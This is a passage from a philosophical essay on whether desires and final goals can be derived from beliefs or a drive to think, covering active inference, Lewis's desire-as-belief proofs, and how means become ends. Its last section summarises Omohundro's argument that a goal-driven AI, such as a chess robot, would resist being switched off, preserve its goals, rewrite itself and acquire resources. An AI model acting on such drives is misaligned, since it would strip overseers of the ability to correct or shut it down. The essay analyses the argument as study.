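Many of these objections apply to only one version of the theory. Junker and colleagues distinguish an "optimistic" version, in which agents stubbornly predict good outcomes, from a "preference" version, which began with the 2015 work on expected free energy. The optimistic version does reduce desires to predictions, and it has trouble with contaminated wells. In the preference version, the agent stores what it has learned about the world in two tables of numbers, A and B, and its prior preferences in a third, C.

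They imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue, in a world where everything turns out to be blue. It updates A and comes to expect blue everywhere, but C doesn't change, so it still prefers red. Like the prisoner, it can expect one thing and want another without confusion. C guides its choices and doesn't change to fit the evidence, which is roughly how Smith and other followers of Hume describe desires.

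The preference version may be a good theory of motivation, but it still contains desires and calls them beliefs. Friston's side could insist that C does contain beliefs. Friston and colleagues defined preferred outcomes in 2015 as the ones an agent expects, before any evidence, to bring about by its behaviour, and a 2022 textbook that Friston co-wrote presents the theory as replacing value with prior belief. However, in this field a "belief" can be any probability distribution, whatever its role in the agent. Parr and Friston also acknowledge that with expected free energy, prior beliefs about outcomes are not part of the agent's model of how its observations come about.

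The free energy principle doesn't rule out desires either. If it means only that we can describe anything that persists as if it minimised free energy, it applies to rocks and drops of oil as well as to people, and it leaves open what goes on inside them. People might persist partly because they have desires. Klein similarly thinks the principle may avoid the dark room problem, but only as a highly idealised model that isn't literally true.

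### Does minimising free energy make an agent curious?

Even if prior preferences have to come from elsewhere, the theory might still show that every agent has a drive to think. Its defenders often argue that an agent that has to minimise free energy now must also expect to minimise it in the future. The agent will therefore choose the policy with the lowest expected free energy, and it will be curious because information gain lowers expected free energy.

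Millidge and colleagues found a gap in this argument. Free energy in the present has two parts. One measures how badly the agent's beliefs account for what it observes, and the other measures how far those beliefs have moved from what it believed before. An agent that minimises the total explains its observations while changing its beliefs as little as possible. When they extended free energy to the future in what they consider the natural way, larger changes in belief still increased the total. An agent that minimises this extended version therefore tries to get what it prefers while exploring as little as it can.

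Expected free energy equals this extended quantity minus the expected information gain. The agent is curious because Friston and his colleagues defined expected free energy to reward curiosity, and the free energy principle alone doesn't require that definition. Millidge and colleagues don't object to using it, but they leave open which quantity the principle does require. They mention that it might be possible to derive curiosity in the older version of the theory, which treats time as continuous.

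They also propose an alternative, in which the agent minimises the difference between what it predicts will happen and what it desires to happen. This objective does reward information gain. But the agent needs an accurate model of the world and a separate model biased towards what it desires, so the proposal still depends on desires. It would also make the traveller behave strangely. If he has nothing to learn and his prior preference for water is 0.9, he will choose a path that has water nine times in ten over one that always has water, because the first matches his preference exactly. Raising his preference to 0.999 would reduce the problem but not remove it, since a thirsty man doesn't want to go without water even one time in a thousand.

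### Where do prior preferences come from?

Friston and colleagues recognised in 2012 that prior beliefs need an explanation too. They describe a hierarchy in which slower processes set the priors for faster ones. For example, years of learning shape what a person expects to see at a glance, and natural selection shapes what she expects from birth. They suggest that natural selection may work like a statistical method for choosing between models.

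Wanting may reduce to predicting, but a baby expects milk because of which of her ancestors survived and had children, not because she is trying to predict the world accurately. Klein also points out that natural selection requires organisms to reproduce, and that the free energy principle does little to explain reproduction.

In simulations, researchers usually choose the prior preferences themselves. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that these preferences determine the agent's goal, and that the field has paid hardly any attention to how to specify them. They compare four ways to specify them, using hard or soft goals with or without intermediate goals. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) likewise encodes its agent's goals as prior preferences over observations.

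Sajid and colleagues (2021) tried to make an agent learn its preferences instead. According to Junker and colleagues, the simulated agent first explores without any preferences. It then starts to prefer whatever it observes most often, and gradually shifts from exploring to seeking that out. This is the closest active inference comes to deriving a goal from a drive to learn.

Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random from the only menu. He notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, decides that he must like it, and eats it happily for the rest of his life. In one simulation, an agent that ran into obstacles more often than it reached the target learned to prefer the obstacles.

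Exploring alone doesn't give this agent its goals, because the researchers added the rule that makes it prefer frequent outcomes. They could as easily have added the opposite rule, and an agent that had learned the same things would then have preferred rare outcomes. The rule also describes people poorly. We can often tell from one mouthful whether we like a dish, and someone who has had toothache every day for a year doesn't start to prefer it.

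## Can wanting be reduced to believing that something is good?

A man who has had toothache for a year expects it to continue but doesn't want it to, and the natural explanation is that he thinks toothache is bad. According to one of the oldest theories of desire, people want only what they see as good. If wanting something is the same as judging it good, then desires are beliefs, though not predictions.

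Thomas Aquinas gave the classic statement of the view philosophers call "the guise of the good" in *The Objects of the Will*, part of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*. He thought that the will always aims at something a person takes to be good, whether or not it is. A woman can therefore want a drink that is in fact poison. "Good" here doesn't mean "morally good", as Tenenbaum (2013) points out in *Guise of the Good*. A burglar may know that stealing is wrong and still see something good in having the money.

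### What the view would explain

Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, though he has no purpose for it and sees nothing attractive about it. We would struggle to understand him. Warren Quinn's example is a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios. If he sees nothing good in doing so, his behaviour looks more like a tic than like something he wants to do.

The view would also explain how people reason from what they want to what they should do. *The Guise of the Good* (Velleman, 1992) discusses Davidson's example of a cook who adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. Nothing about what to do follows from the cook's belief, "sage will improve the taste", and the content of his desire, "I improve the taste". But if his desire amounts to the judgement that improving the taste would be good, he can infer that there is something good about adding sage.

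On the simplest version of the view, goals would depend on thinking even in someone with no drive to think. Suppose a mother wants her son to become a doctor because she believes that doctors lead good lives. Then a doctor friend tells her, unasked, what the work is like, and she stops believing this. If her desire was that belief, she has lost the desire too. Followers of Hume already accept that new information can change instrumental goals, but on this view it could also change a final goal directly.

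The answer depends on what "good" means. Thomas Hobbes thought that people call "good" whatever they happen to desire. If he was right, everyone desires what they call good, but only because they apply the word to what they already desire. The view that wanting is believing something is good makes goals depend on thought only if there is a standard of goodness apart from what the person wants. Even then, two people who reason equally well might disagree about what is good, and so have different goals.

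### Wanting without approving

Some people seem to want things they don't think are good. Gary Watson describes a squash player who has just lost and feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent, though he sees no value in doing it. Augustine recalled stealing pears as a boy because it was forbidden. People with depression can seem to believe something is good without wanting it. A woman may be sure that it would be good to see her friends but have no wish to see them.

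Tenenbaum and others reply that a desire is an appearance that something is good, rather than a belief that it is. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we measure them. Similarly, hitting his opponent may look good to the squash player even though he knows it isn't. This view also helps explain how babies and animals can want things without having a concept of goodness. A thing may appear good to them in the way it attracts them, without their thinking that it is good.

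The reply explains the squash player's desire well. But if desires are like illusions, he could keep thinking correctly about his opponent and still want to hit him. Thought therefore has much less control over goals in the version of the view that best handles the counterexamples.

Velleman offers harder cases. In one, a man in despair smashes crockery because doing so is worthless. If he thought it would make him feel better, he would stop, since he has given up on feeling better. Another is Milton's Satan, who declares in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe suggested that Satan might see something good in evil, such as the freedom of refusing to submit. Velleman calls this "a rather sappy Satan", because a Satan who pursues evil for the sake of freedom still loves the good.

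In *How Sinful Is Sin?*, Taliaferro and Knuths (2023) defend the older view against such cases. They hold that people do what appears good to them, or at least the least bad thing available. One could say that to the man in despair, smashing plates appears less bad than sitting still. But if our only evidence for this is that he smashed them, we are using "good" as Hobbes did, for whatever a person wants.

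Velleman thinks philosophers have been misled by comparing desire to belief. Belief aims at the truth, but he argues that desire is more like a daydream, which doesn't. We can't desire what seems impossible or what we think we already have, so desire has to track what is attainable, but not what is worth attaining.

### Lewis's test

In two papers, *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996), David Lewis tried to refute mathematically the claim that a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it would be good. He counted as a desire any state that moves us, including a cool sense of duty.

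Let A be some proposition, such as "the council will build a bypass", and let Å (read "A-halo") be the proposition that A would be good. P(Å) is how probable a resident thinks Å is, and V(A) is how desirable she finds A, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis's argument, in the simpler form he gave in 1996, begins as follows:

1. For any rational person, V(A) = P(Å), both before and after she learns anything.
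2. Learning that A is true leaves V(A) unchanged.
3. If she learned A, her probability for Å would become P(Å | A), the probability of Å given A. By step 1, that would also be her new V(A).
4. By step 2, her new V(A) is the same as the old one, so P(Å | A) = P(Å).

Step 4 means that A and Å are independent, so learning whether the council builds the bypass gives her no evidence about whether it would be good. Since step 1 applies to every rational state of mind, A and Å must remain independent whatever she learns.

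A and Å can't always stay independent when an agent's beliefs change. Suppose that she gives A a probability of 0.5 and Å a probability of 0.4, and that the two start out independent. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of them is true. This rules out the possibility that both are false, and she divides the probabilities of the other three possibilities by their total, 0.7, so that they add up to 1 again.

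| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Built, and not good | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Not built, but would be good | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Not built, and would not be good | 0.3 | 0 |

Her probability for Å rises from 0.4 to 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57. But her probability for Å given that the council builds the bypass, P(Å | A), is still 0.4. By step 1 she desires the bypass to degree 0.57. If she then heard that the council was going to build it, her desire would have to drop to 0.4, but by step 2 it can't change.

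The result depends little on the numbers chosen. Learning "A or Å" always divides P(Å) by the probability that at least one of them is true, which raises P(Å) unless she was already certain of that. It never affects P(Å | A), because it rules out only cases in which A is false. Saying that desire and belief match only roughly doesn't help either. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the gap can be large and that either can exceed the other.

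Lewis concluded that we should reject step 1. If he was right, the proof rules out both the reduction of desires to beliefs and the milder idea that they are different states which a rational person keeps in agreement.

Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, thinks the proof must contain a mistake because it would prove too much. The proof doesn't depend on what "good" means, so Å could mean that A is best by the resident's own standards, given everything she cares about. The proof would then show that rationality can't require her desires to match even this belief, which hardly any follower of Hume would accept.

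### What the replies give up

Step 2 looks odd at first, since people often lose interest in things once they have them. Lewis justifies it with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which the desirability of A is an average over all the ways A could come true, each weighted by its probability given A. Learning A doesn't change those probabilities, so if the value of each complete possibility stays fixed, the average does too.

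In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson reply that step 2 contradicts Jeffrey's own theory. Jeffrey measured desirability by how welcome a piece of news would be, and put news that one already has at zero. Suppose a friend has fallen overboard and has an even chance of rescue. If hearing of her rescue would be worth 1 and hearing of her death −1, the two average zero. A lifeboat then appears, and her chance rises to 99%. If the gap between the two outcomes is still 2, their average, weighted by probability, is zero only if rescue is worth 0.02 and death −1.98. As the rescue becomes certain, its desirability falls to zero, so learning A does change V(A).

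Bradley and Stefánsson don't think this saves the thesis Lewis attacked, because they have a simpler objection to it. Suppose Bob has fallen in as well. We might be 95% sure it would be good to save Ann, and our desire to save both might be about twice as strong as our desire to save Ann. On Lewis's version of the thesis, we would have to be 190% sure it would be good to save both. That is impossible, so the thesis needs degrees of goodness as well as degrees of belief.

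They therefore prefer a proposal in Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, that a rational person desires A as much as the goodness she expects if A is true:

V(A) = Σ i × P(G<sub>i</sub> | A)

Here G<sub>i</sub> is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. If goodness is the number of friends saved, and Bob will almost certainly drown, then saving Ann scores about 1 and saving both scores 2.

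But Bradley and Stefánsson have just argued that learning A changes the left-hand side of this equation, and it doesn't seem to change the right-hand side. They solve this by letting the meaning of G<sub>i</sub> shift. Once we know that Ann is safe, a world in which she is safe no longer counts as good to the same degree as before. They therefore give up the idea that people's beliefs about goodness are about a fixed set of propositions.

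They say that someone who believes in objective value needn't worry about this, because the order of worlds from better to worse can stay the same while the numbers change, as when we move the zero on a thermometer. That is a fair answer, but the equation doesn't show where the order comes from. Broome points out that a follower of Hume who thinks it comes from people's desires and an opponent who denies this can both accept the equation.

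Hájek and Pettit also let the meaning of "good" vary, so that Å depends on the state of mind of whoever is thinking it, much as the meaning of "here" depends on where the speaker is. Lewis had anticipated this move and called it too easy, since we can nearly always find some proposition with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit reply that several serious ethical theories make "good" depend on the speaker's attitudes. However, if what the resident calls good depends partly on what she wants, her beliefs about goodness can't be the only source of her wants.

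Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, changes the equation instead, to V(A) = P(Å | A). The resident's desire for the bypass then stays at 0.4 after her friend speaks and after the council announces its decision, so there is no contradiction. But her desire is now a conditional belief rather than a belief in any proposition. Lewis also proved that, except in trivial cases, no proposition has a probability that always equals a given conditional probability.

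Suppose that A describes an entire possible world, including what is good in it. Under Price's equation, V(A) is then 1 or 0 whatever the person believes, because given A it is certain either that A would be good or that it wouldn't. All rational people would therefore agree on the value of each complete world, and would differ only about which world is likely to be actual. Lewis called this "Desire by Necessity" and said that it was the wrong way to oppose Hume. Beliefs about goodness would guide everyone's choices, but only because everyone also desired the good.

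In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggest measuring an action's desirability by what it would cause rather than by what it indicates. Suppose a daughter hears that her father has called an ambulance. This is bad news, because people who call ambulances are usually ill. But if he is ill, calling one was the best thing he could do. On the causal measure, learning that he called makes the call seem more desirable, because he now seems more likely to need it. Step 2 of the proof therefore fails.

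This measure leaves out part of what we ordinarily call desire, such as the daughter's hope that her father hasn't called an ambulance. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, also shows that the problem returns if a person knows the objective chances of everything relevant, because a very similar proof then works with chances in place of her degrees of belief. One way of stating the causal theory blocks this second proof, but Williams has separate objections to it.

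Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep both the original equation and step 2 but restrict what people can learn. They separate facts, such as whether the council builds the bypass, from evaluations, such as whether it would be good. If the two start out independent, learning only facts keeps them independent. The friend's message mixes the two, so the restriction excludes it. But then the resident could never treat the council's decision as evidence that the bypass is a good idea, even if she knew the council had studied the question for years.

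Lewis's proof therefore rules out only a very strict match between desires and beliefs. The looser matches remain possible, but none of them shows that thinking gives people their goals. Price's version requires everyone to desire the good, and neither the mathematics nor the example of Satan gives us a reason to think that everyone does.

### Trading beliefs against desires

Another mathematical result seems to make beliefs and desires interchangeable. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the obliqueness thesis, points out that we can change an agent's probabilities and adjust its utilities so that it still makes the same choices.

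Suppose that a woman with a market stall has to stock either ice cream or soup. She thinks that a hot day and a cold day are equally likely, and her utility is simply her profit. A second stallholder thinks that a hot day is twice as likely as a cold one, but any profit she makes on a hot day is worth only half as much to her. (Perhaps she would rather be swimming.)

| Stock | First woman's utility: hot, cold | Her expected utility | Second woman's utility: hot, cold | Her expected utility |
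|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 10, 2 | 6 | 5, 2 | 4 |
| Soup | 4, 9 | 6.5 | 2, 9 | 4.33 |

Both women choose soup. If the second woman had the new probabilities but the old utilities, she would choose ice cream, by 7.33 to 5.67. With both changes, each of her totals is two thirds of the first woman's, so the two will also rank any other stock in the same order.

The method works for any number of possible worlds. We choose a positive number k(w) for each world w, multiply the probability of that world by k(w), and divide the utility of every outcome in it by k(w):

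P′(w) = P(w) × k(w) / Z

U′(o, w) = U(o) / k(w)

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we calculate expected utility, k(w) cancels in every world, leaving only a division by Z, which can't affect the ranking. In the example, k is 2 for a hot day and 1 for a cold day, and Z is 1.5. The method requires utility to depend on the world as well as on the outcome. If £10 had to be worth the same in hot and cold weather, we could work out each woman's probabilities from the bets she was willing to take.

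We couldn't tell the women apart even by watching them learn. Suppose both hear a forecast that is three times as likely before a hot day as before a cold one. The first woman now puts the odds of a hot day at 3 to 1, and the second at 6 to 1. Ice cream now beats soup by 8 to 5.25 for the first and by 4.57 to 3 for the second, so both switch to ice cream.

Taylor concludes that several combinations of beliefs and values can explain an agent's behaviour equally well. She uses this to argue against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Hardly anyone thinks that beliefs are independent of intelligence, and if we can explain the same behaviour either more by the agent's beliefs or more by its values, it is hard to see how values could be independent of it either. She considers this argument weaker than some of her others.

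The result does show that choices alone don't settle what someone believes and what she wants. It also causes some trouble for Lewis's opponents because, as Hájek and Pettit note, even in Jeffrey's theory several pairs of probabilities and desirabilities represent the same person equally well, and V(A) = P(Å) can hold for one pair and fail for another. Whether the equation holds would then depend partly on the scale we chose, just as water freezes at zero degrees in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit.

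It doesn't follow that the stallholders' goals are beliefs, because their choices aren't our only evidence. We can also ask each of them how likely a hot day is, and then count the hot days. If half the days turn out hot, the second woman was wrong about the weather, even though she stocked the stall just as the first woman did. But no count of hot days could show that the first woman was wrong to care less about money in the heat.

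The trade can't reverse the order of two outcomes within a world, because k(w) is always positive. An honest football manager prefers winning to losing in every possible world, so no such trade can turn him into one who wants to lose.

Taylor mentions that this limit can be avoided by giving all agents the same utility function. They all want as much as possible of some unknown quantity and differ only in what they believe will produce it. The honest manager believes that winning produces it, and the bribed manager believes that losing does. These beliefs fit everything both managers do, but nothing they could learn about football, even by playing more matches, would show either of them to be mistaken. Followers of Hume use "desire" to mean a state like this, which decides the result a manager tries for and which no evidence counts against. The manager with the sealed envelope, however, does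 have a belief about what he is supposed to achieve, because he can open the envelope and find out that he was wrong.

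## How do means turn into ends?

A desire that depends on evidence may turn into one that no evidence counts against. Suppose the bribed football manager goes on losing matches for years. At first he loses only for the money, so he would stop if he heard that the syndicate was bankrupt. He gradually comes to take pride in a well-arranged defeat, and when the syndicate does go bankrupt, he carries on. Losing has become a final goal for him, but he would never have taken it up if he hadn't worked out that it would pay. If many goals develop this way, thought has a large part in producing them, even if Hume was right that reason can't move anyone by itself.

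### Money and virtue

The usual example is the love of money. John Stuart Mill explained it by association in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Money is no more desirable in itself than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people first want it for what it will buy. But they associate it with so many other things they want that some of them come to want it for itself. Mill observed that the desire to have money can be stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires it once served fade. He thought people come to love virtue in much the same way, after first valuing good conduct only for the pleasure it brings and the pain it prevents.

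These examples seem to contradict Mill's view that people want nothing for its own sake except happiness. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called the contradiction "naked and glaring". Mill had tried to avoid it by saying that money has become part of the miser's happiness, as music is part of a music lover's. But by "happiness" he meant pleasure and freedom from pain, and coins can't be part of a feeling. Mill could answer that having the coins pleases the miser. But he also thought that wanting a thing and finding the idea of it pleasant are the same state of mind, so the pleasure can't explain the want. We then learn no more about what a particular person wants from "everyone wants happiness" than from "everyone maximises utility".

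Mill describes a second way a purpose can become independent of pleasure, through habit. A man of firm principles may keep his promises long after it has stopped giving him any pleasure. Mill says that such a man often wants to do a thing only because he is set on doing it, whereas at first he was set on doing it because he wanted to. However, habit can also make people do things they don't want to do, like a smoker who lights up while trying to quit. Association is therefore the better explanation of new final goals. Mill adds that a purpose's origin in habit is no reason to think it good.

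### After the original motive has gone

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, thought adult motives in general developed the way the miser's did. He was arguing against theories that explain everything adults want by a few inborn motives. William McDougall, for example, had traced a collector's love of bric-a-brac, a philanthropist's kindness and a mother's care for her children to the same parental instinct. Allport accepted that all adult motives grew out of earlier ones, but held that the remaining connection was "historical, not functional", meaning that the earlier motives no longer sustain the later ones.

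In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living and later becomes a wealthy banker. He no longer needs a sailor's wages, yet he longs for the sea more every year. In another, a young mother doesn't want her baby and looks after him only because she fears the law and the neighbours. She grows to love him and stands by him when he turns out to be a criminal who costs her money and disgraces her.

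Allport also cited experiments:

- Rats that had learned a task only because they were hungry often went on performing it when they were full.
- Rats trained to take a long, difficult path kept using it for a time after they had learned a short and easy one.
- An experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid, which made them scratch. A month later he could find no irritation under the microscope, but the rats were still scratching a great deal.
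- A shellfish that burrows with the tides kept to the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides.
- Factory workers who had speeded up for a bonus kept up the pace when the bonus ended.

Most of these experiments show only that behaviour can outlast its cause. The shellfish doesn't seem to want anything, and the rats may have scratched out of habit. We have better evidence of a goal when an agent whose usual method fails looks for another way to get the same result, as the banker might by buying a yacht. Allport mentions one experiment like this, in which people who were made to stop a task went back to it despite considerable opposition. But the wish to finish a task usually disappears when the task is done. His everyday examples support him better than the experiments do, but they are anecdotal.

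McDougall had already raised an objection to this kind of theory. If a skill can become a motive, people should feel a growing urge to walk, talk and get dressed as they get better at these things, but they don't. Allport accepted this and limited his principle to skills people are still learning. Children learning to talk do it for its own sake, and a new driver badly wants to master driving, but later both skills just serve other purposes. Art, science and love can interest people for a lifetime because nobody ever fully masters them.

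The amended principle fits a scientist well, but not some of Allport's other examples. The banker presumably long ago learned all he needed to know about sailing, and the miser isn't perfecting a skill. Allport could reply that a hoard is never complete either, but in that sense walking is never complete, since one can always walk further.

Allport lists curiosity among the motives that people take for instincts but might acquire. He describes a student who takes a course because it is compulsory or meets at a convenient hour, and who ends up absorbed in the subject for life. Cases like this suggest that a wish to understand something can begin as a means to other goals. Those goals would then have produced a drive to think, and not the reverse. But the student may already have been curious, and have acquired only an interest in that subject.

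### Choosing ends while looking for means

Mill and Allport both describe people who start with a definite end and then find means to it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American philosopher John Dewey denied that thinking about means usually has to wait for a fixed end. He used a comic tale by Charles Lamb about villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like the taste so much that they keep building houses around pigs and burning the houses down. Dewey pointed out that if we could judge an end without considering the means, the villagers would not be acting foolishly, since they get the pork they wanted.

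Dewey also thought that people are active before they have any ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that he started his account with impulses instead of desires, because a desire has a fixed object while an impulse can develop in various directions. Children constantly move about even when they aren't trying to achieve anything. A child who likes banging on saucepans might become a drummer or a carpenter, depending partly on what the banging turns out to be good for.

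McDonald quotes Dewey's view that how much someone values an end is better measured by "the care he devotes to obtaining and using the means" than by what he says about it. A boy may say he longs to play the violin and then find, after a month of practising scales, that he doesn't want to very much.

Dewey is right that people often find out what they want by finding out what it takes to get it. But the villagers' method is silly only because they have other uses for their houses. Thinking about means shows them that two of their wants conflict, as Hume would expect, but doesn't give them a new want. Dewey also held that means and ends differ only in which comes first. That may be true of rehearsals for a violinist who comes to enjoy them as much as concerts, but she is unlikely to come to value the bus fare to rehearsals for its own sake.

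### Needing something to live for

The accounts so far explain how a person's existing goals can produce new ones without the person intending it. Schmidtz and Harry Frankfurt think people also need final goals, and this need might lead them to acquire some.

Schmidtz's example was Kate, who became a surgeon because she wanted to settle on a career. He thinks that her wish for a career, like other people's wish for a spouse, comes under a more general wish to find something to live for. The most ambitious version of his account goes roughly like this:

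1. Kate wants to survive, simply because human beings do.
2. Her will to survive will weaken unless she has something to live for, so she has a reason to find something.
3. Settling on a career is one way of finding something to live for.
4. She settles on surgery, and comes to pursue it for its own sake.
5. She now has a further reason to survive, because she can't be a surgeon if she is dead.

Her goals now form a circle in which each supports the next. Unlike the man who wanted health only to earn money for his doctor, she had a starting point, because she wanted to survive before she had any reason to. Schmidtz compares that first desire to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, and says a desire to be happy or to avoid boredom could play the same role.

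Schmidtz argues that having something to live for is no longer Kate's only reason for wanting her goals. He imagines that her husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him just to have someone to live for, she ought to drop her devotion, which no longer serves that purpose, and look for a replacement. She can't do that, because she loved him and not just his role as someone to live for.

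This comes close to deriving final goals from something more basic, but the wish for something to live for doesn't determine what Kate should live for. She gives up on playing jazz guitar professionally because her friends can't bear her playing and she wants to be good at what she does, which is a separate desire. If no option stands out, Schmidtz says she should eventually pick one and hope to grow into it. He claims only to have shown how a final goal can be rational as a choice, not that the goal is rational in itself.

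Frankfurt thinks final goals are useful because they give people something worthwhile to do. In an essay that Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt imagines someone who could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. A life devoted to this would mean less to the person than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied activity. In his lecture *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) adds that a life in which every goal was a means to another might keep someone busy but could never fully satisfy them.

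It is less clear how anyone could act on this need. Frankfurt believes that our final goals come from love, and that we can't love something just by deciding to or by reasoning our way to it. Parents usually see their children as valuable because they love them, not the other way round. He also argues that nobody can work out what to care about without already caring about something, since "no one can pull himself up by his own bootstraps". On his view, the need for final goals explains why it is good to have them, but love explains which ones we have. Schmidtz partly explains how we could act on the need by pointing out that people who want someone to love can spend time with others and gradually become devoted to one of them.

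Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, doubts that anyone could lack final goals. A man may go to work only to pay the rent, and pay the rent only to have somewhere to live, but it is hard to keep listing his reasons without reaching something he values for itself. Final goals are also quite ordinary, since someone can play tennis for its own sake, even half-heartedly. If Moran is right, a need for final goals can't explain how people get their first ones, because they always have some. As a teenager, Kate did lack a goal large enough to build a life around, but Moran sees no proof that a good life requires one.

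### Goals that help people think

None of these needs is a need to think. *In Praise of Folly*, a 2024 article by the cognitive scientists Junyi Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz, comes closest to deriving goals from a drive to think. It asks why people pursue so many goals that seem to have no use, even as a way of gaining information. Its answer is that a goal gives people's thinking a structure, whether or not the goal is sensible or achievable. Someone told only to "think of something new" has little to guide them, but a child who wants to cross the room without touching the floor can come up with plans and see at once which ones would fail.

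Earlier experiments by Chu and Schulz provide some of the evidence. Four- and five-year-olds fetched and searched for things efficiently when they simply needed to get them, but went to unnecessary trouble when they were playing. They also inferred that other people were playing when those people acted inefficiently for no apparent reason.

The experiments show that young children make play needlessly difficult for themselves, but not that they do it to think better. A child hopping home on one leg is probably just having fun. The benefit to her thinking may explain why human beings evolved to enjoy such games, as nutrition explains why they enjoy food. According to the article, the benefit also reaches other people, because plans can stay useful after people give up the goals behind them. Alchemists never turned lead into gold, but they improved methods of distillation that later chemists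 went on using.

If the proposal is right, an agent that wanted only to think well would have a reason to adopt other goals. But almost any goal with enough structure would do. Trying to touch as much of the floor as possible, for example, makes a good game. The agent would also drop most of these goals when the game ended, so a further process, such as Mill's association, would have to turn some of them into lasting ones.

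### Goals that other goals depend on

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that there is a sharp line between means and ends. He asks us to imagine sorting genes into these two groups. Some genes, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, hardly ever change, while others evolve around them in ways that help to pass them on. The chlorophyll genes came early and later genes came to depend on them, so evolution can't easily replace them without breaking everything else. Their stability doesn't show that they are evolution's ends and the other genes are means.

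Ngo thinks human goals develop similarly. A child starts with a few early values and finds strategies for achieving them. Over time, these strategies become goals, which need their own strategies. We can then describe people's goals by asking which have power over which, and which would be easiest to replace, without calling any of them final.

Ngo's comparison explains well why some goals are so hard to give up. But a goal that many others depend on can be hard to give up simply because it is useful. A woman may hate driving and still find it almost impossible to give up her car, because her job, her children's school and her weekends all depend on it. That doesn't mean she wants to drive for its own sake. To find that out, we would have to ask whether she would keep driving if nothing depended on it.

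Critics of the comparison have pointed out that plenty of people do a job for forty years and never grow to love it. People also love some things, such as chocolate, the first time they try them, without first valuing them as a means to something else. Such cases also count against Nick Land's claim that all final values are overgrown means, at least as a claim about individual lives. Means sometimes turn into ends, but they don't always, and people can acquire ends in other ways.

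Another reply compares goals to the staff of a growing company. The founders hire people to help them, those people hire others, and the staff may start telling the founders what to do. If the founders could press a button that kept everyone working for the original purpose without any drawbacks, it seems they would press it. An agent that was good enough at reasoning might similarly stop its means from becoming ends, in which case this source of new goals would matter less for more intelligent agents. But stopping means from becoming ends could have drawbacks. Schmidtz observes that someone who eats broccoli because he likes the taste may be healthier than someone who eats it for his health. If so, a person who cares about health has a reason to let eating broccoli become an end in itself.

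### Where a goal came from and what it needs now

An agent that adopted a goal for the sake of understanding may no longer want it for that reason, even unconsciously. Allport gives the example of a banker who first went to sea for the wages and now longs for the sea. Offering him a sailor's wages to stay at home wouldn't cure his longing.

An agent that adopted a goal as a means can lose its original reason for it in two ways. It may stop wanting what the goal led to, or stop believing that the goal leads there. Mill's miser still wants money when he no longer wants anything it could buy, but his desire might not survive the second kind of loss. If the government cancelled the banknotes under his mattress, he would probably despair, and he would stop collecting them. He seems to want purchasing power for its own sake, even though he never intends to use it. A final goal can therefore still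 depend on a belief about what something is good for.

Allport's good workman passes both tests. He learned to work carefully because it earned him money and praise. He now has enough to live on and works among builders who cut corners. He knows his standards lose him business, but he still can't bring himself to do a sloppy job.

Asking whether a goal could exist without a drive to think can therefore mean asking either whether it could have arisen without the drive or whether it could continue without it. Take the girl who took radios apart out of curiosity and became an engineer. Her brother might have come to care about good radios just as much by repairing them for pocket money, so the same goal could have arisen without curiosity. To find out what she wants now, we could offer her the design for a perfect radio, sealed in a case so that she could never learn how it works. She will put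 it into production if she has come to care about the radios themselves, but she will have little use for it if she still wants good radios only for the sake of understanding them.

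## Does greater intelligence push goals in one direction?

The engineer who took radios apart out of curiosity and her brother, who repaired them for pocket money, wanted different things, but both needed tools and had to learn how radios work. If intelligent agents are good at seeing what they need, their instrumental goals may become more alike as they become more intelligent, whatever their final goals are. Whether their final goals also change, and in the same direction, is a separate question.

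### A robot that wants to play chess

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will share certain "drives". He uses the word for tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a short talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he derives them for a robot that cares only about playing chess:

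- Self-improvement: a better algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a reason to rewrite its own software. A careless change could do lasting harm, so it also has a reason to study itself first.
- Goal preservation: if the robot came to want something else, it would play less chess.
- Self-protection: if somebody turns the robot off, it will play no more chess.
- Resource acquisition: with more space, time, energy and matter, it could play more chess or play it better.

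Every step assumes that the robot wants to play chess. A robot that didn't care what happened would have no reason to prefer a better algorithm or to mind being turned off. The argument only works if the robot has a goal, though Omohundro says he doesn't care which. His drives are therefore instrumental goals. He derives something like a drive to optimise from an agent's goals, whereas the philosophers in earlier chapters hoped to do the reverse.

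He allows three exceptions to goal preservation. A system might want its stored utility function to have the value zero, which it could achieve by overwriting that function. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save space. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge that others can see, to deter them from harming it. Like Häggström's paperclip-maker, which agreed to care about ecosystems in return for paperclips, such a system changes its final goals to serve the goals it already has.

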